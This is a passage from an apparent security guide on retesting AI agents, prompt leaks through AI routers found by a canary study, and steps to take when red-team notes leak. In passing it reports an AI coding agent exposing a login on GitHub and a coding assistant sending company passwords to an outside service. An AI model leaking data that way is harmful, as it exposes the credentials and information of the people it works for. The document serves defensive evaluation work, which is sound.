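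Repeating a test is still worthwhile where behaviour is unstable. The CIMemories benchmark (abstract reprinted on Schneier on Security) tests whether models disclose personal details from memory in tasks where they don't belong. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% with one task to 9.6% with 40, and to 25.1% when each prompt ran five times, because the model leaked different details each time. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, but a team that had tested it with one task would have found almost no violations.

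### When to test again

| Change | What it can undo | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | It may add an exit, or complete a path with an old tool | Redraw the map, inspect the tool list and try the new exit |
| A changed permission | An old tool may now publish data or open other projects | Inspect the login and try both |
| A new model | Any leak rate measured on the old one | The sampled trials, for every exit that is still open |
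| A new data source | Strangers may now be able to plant text | Sampled trials with text planted in that source |

A new model can't reopen an exit that the team has removed, so the team can swap models without repeating hundreds of trials.

Some changes come from outside the team. A platform's owner can add a tool to its connector, and a provider may pass some requests to a different model, as Anthropic does with requests its classifiers flag. Before each run, a short program can compare the tool list with the approved one and stop the agent from starting if they differ. It can also log which model answered.

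### Two million prompts with bait in them

None of these tests covers what a model's provider does with the notes after receiving them. Dragos tested that in the study mentioned earlier. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) summarises the result as three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and ignored privacy settings.

Many applications reach models through a router, a service that forwards each prompt to whichever provider is cheapest or best suited, sometimes through several resellers. Every company along the way can read the prompt. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the canaries in the nearly two million prompts included web addresses, passwords, names of private code repositories and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. HD Moore of Dragos sent each canary once, to one provider, so any use of a canary identified its prompt and route. Under30CEO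 reports that Dragos mapped about 2,000 routes, and that hundreds of them included a system it couldn't identify.

Intruders had broken into at least three providers, and at one they had copied every request as it arrived. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that some of the stolen requests were ones the provider had rejected before running the model, which is how Moore could tell that the copying happened where requests entered the provider's system. Thieves took about 200 bait keys in late October, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. The providers knew nothing about it until Dragos told them.

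Resellers were a separate source of leaks. Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers to see which canary logins would be used. Some resellers had logged every prompt, and someone later used the logins in those logs. The resellers didn't need to exploit a flaw because, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, they used the marketplace's standard logging.

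Privacy settings gave less protection than their names suggest. Many services offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts or answers, but intruders stole requests marked this way from two of the breached providers. A Chinese AI laboratory also opened the secret addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked as closed to data collection, even when the prompts went through American companies. MiniMax, a Chinese model provider, said that an automated security system had logged and opened addresses in forwarded prompts, and that it had since turned this off. This could explain the visits, but it also confirms that the system read prompts whose senders had asked for no retention.

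Moore told Cybernews that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". OpenRouter, a model router, says its own systems were not breached. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that the company dropped three providers, withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 services and adopted Dragos's method for its own checks. The magazine says nobody has named the three, but ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, citing OpenRouter's statement, names Together AI, Phala and Novita.

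All three companies have published explanations, which ENTER.CO summarises. Together AI said an AI coding agent had exposed a login on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts. Phala said an attacker had taken over a server. Novita said faulty routing had sent some requests to MiniMax for more than five months.

As *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out, the study doesn't show that all providers leak. It also can't give the share of prompts that outsiders read. It detected only readers who touched the bait, so the true extent of the leaks could be larger. A thief could use red-team notes, for example, without touching any bait.

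Notes sent to an outside model are safer when they pass through fewer intermediaries. Moore recommends that teams run the model themselves or buy access directly from a major provider. Filters that remove keys from prompts are worth turning on, but they don't protect the notes.

Data-retention terms differ between providers even under a direct contract. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. According to Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs*, Anthropic has announced that it will keep data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks that span several requests. Both policies have a safety argument, but an intruder can steal data during the 30 days it is stored. To avoid exposing its private test questions, the ARC Prize Foundation declined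 to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5.

A team can repeat the Dragos test on a small scale by sending canaries, which are invented notes with unique addresses, through each service it uses. If a service opened the addresses in half of all prompts, a batch of five canaries would have about a 3% chance of missing it. Break-ins are harder to catch because they can be brief. Phala dated its intrusion to October 21 and 22, possibly lasting until November 8, so a single batch in September would have missed it. Sending a few canaries every day would be more likely to catch a break-in. The team also has to keep monitoring the addresses, because one address in the Dragos study got its first visit from China after 24 days, and others got visits months later.

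### What to do when notes may have left

AI safety institutes and evaluators don't appear to have published a procedure for leaks of private test material. The closest guidance is from finance, where FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection* advises companies that receive a canary alert to find the source, work out how much leaked, and fix the problem, for example by no longer using the model involved. A leak of red-team notes requires more steps, in this order.

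1. Close the exits. Stop the agent and its scheduled runs, disconnect its outbound tools, and cancel its key to the platform, which may be able to publish data. Do the same for any other agent that shares the key. Don't delete anything yet.

2. Save the traces. Copy them, the network logs and the platform's record of changes to a place the agent's login could never reach. Some connectors let an agent delete traces, and services often discard old logs. Open the copies in a plain-text viewer, since a page that loads images could repeat the leak, as OpenAI's log viewer did.

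3. List every note the session read. Take the list from the recorded tool calls, and look at earlier sessions too. TechRadar describes a coding assistant that sent a file of company passwords to an outside AI service in ten separate sessions over three weeks.

4. Replace exposed keys. This can't wait if a second person is available to start during the first step, because thieves may try a key within seconds. Cancelling the key matters more than deleting the text that contains it. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that an xAI employee's key, exposed on GitHub, still worked nearly two months after a security company had warned the employee. It gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some unreleased.

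5. Warn the developers of affected models, including those whose models the same attack might work on. Say which weakness leaked, when, and whether a working prompt went with it. A person should decide what is urgent, since stored severity scores are unreliable.

6. Retire or replace exposed test items. Record the date of the leak beside each one, so that nobody compares scores from before and after it as if they measured the same thing.

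A team can use network records to estimate the most text that could have leaked, even when the records don't show which notes it came from. Suppose the agent opened 60 notes of 600 characters each and sent four requests of 2,000 characters each to an unknown server. Those requests could hold at most 13 complete notes uncompressed, and more if the agent compressed them, but the notes could be any of the 60. The team should treat all 60 as exposed.

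The warnings in step 5 may fail unless the team has found the right contacts beforehand. TechRadar's *Leading AI companies keep leaking their own information on GitHub* reports that Wiz found exposed keys and other secrets at 65% of the 50 AI companies it examined. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to the companies never arrived, got no answer or led to no fix. A red team that already works with a developer should do better than an outside firm like Wiz.

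The team can still use retired items by writing replacements that test the same skill at the same difficulty, with new canaries, and giving both sets to later models. A model that does much better on the leaked items has probably seen them.
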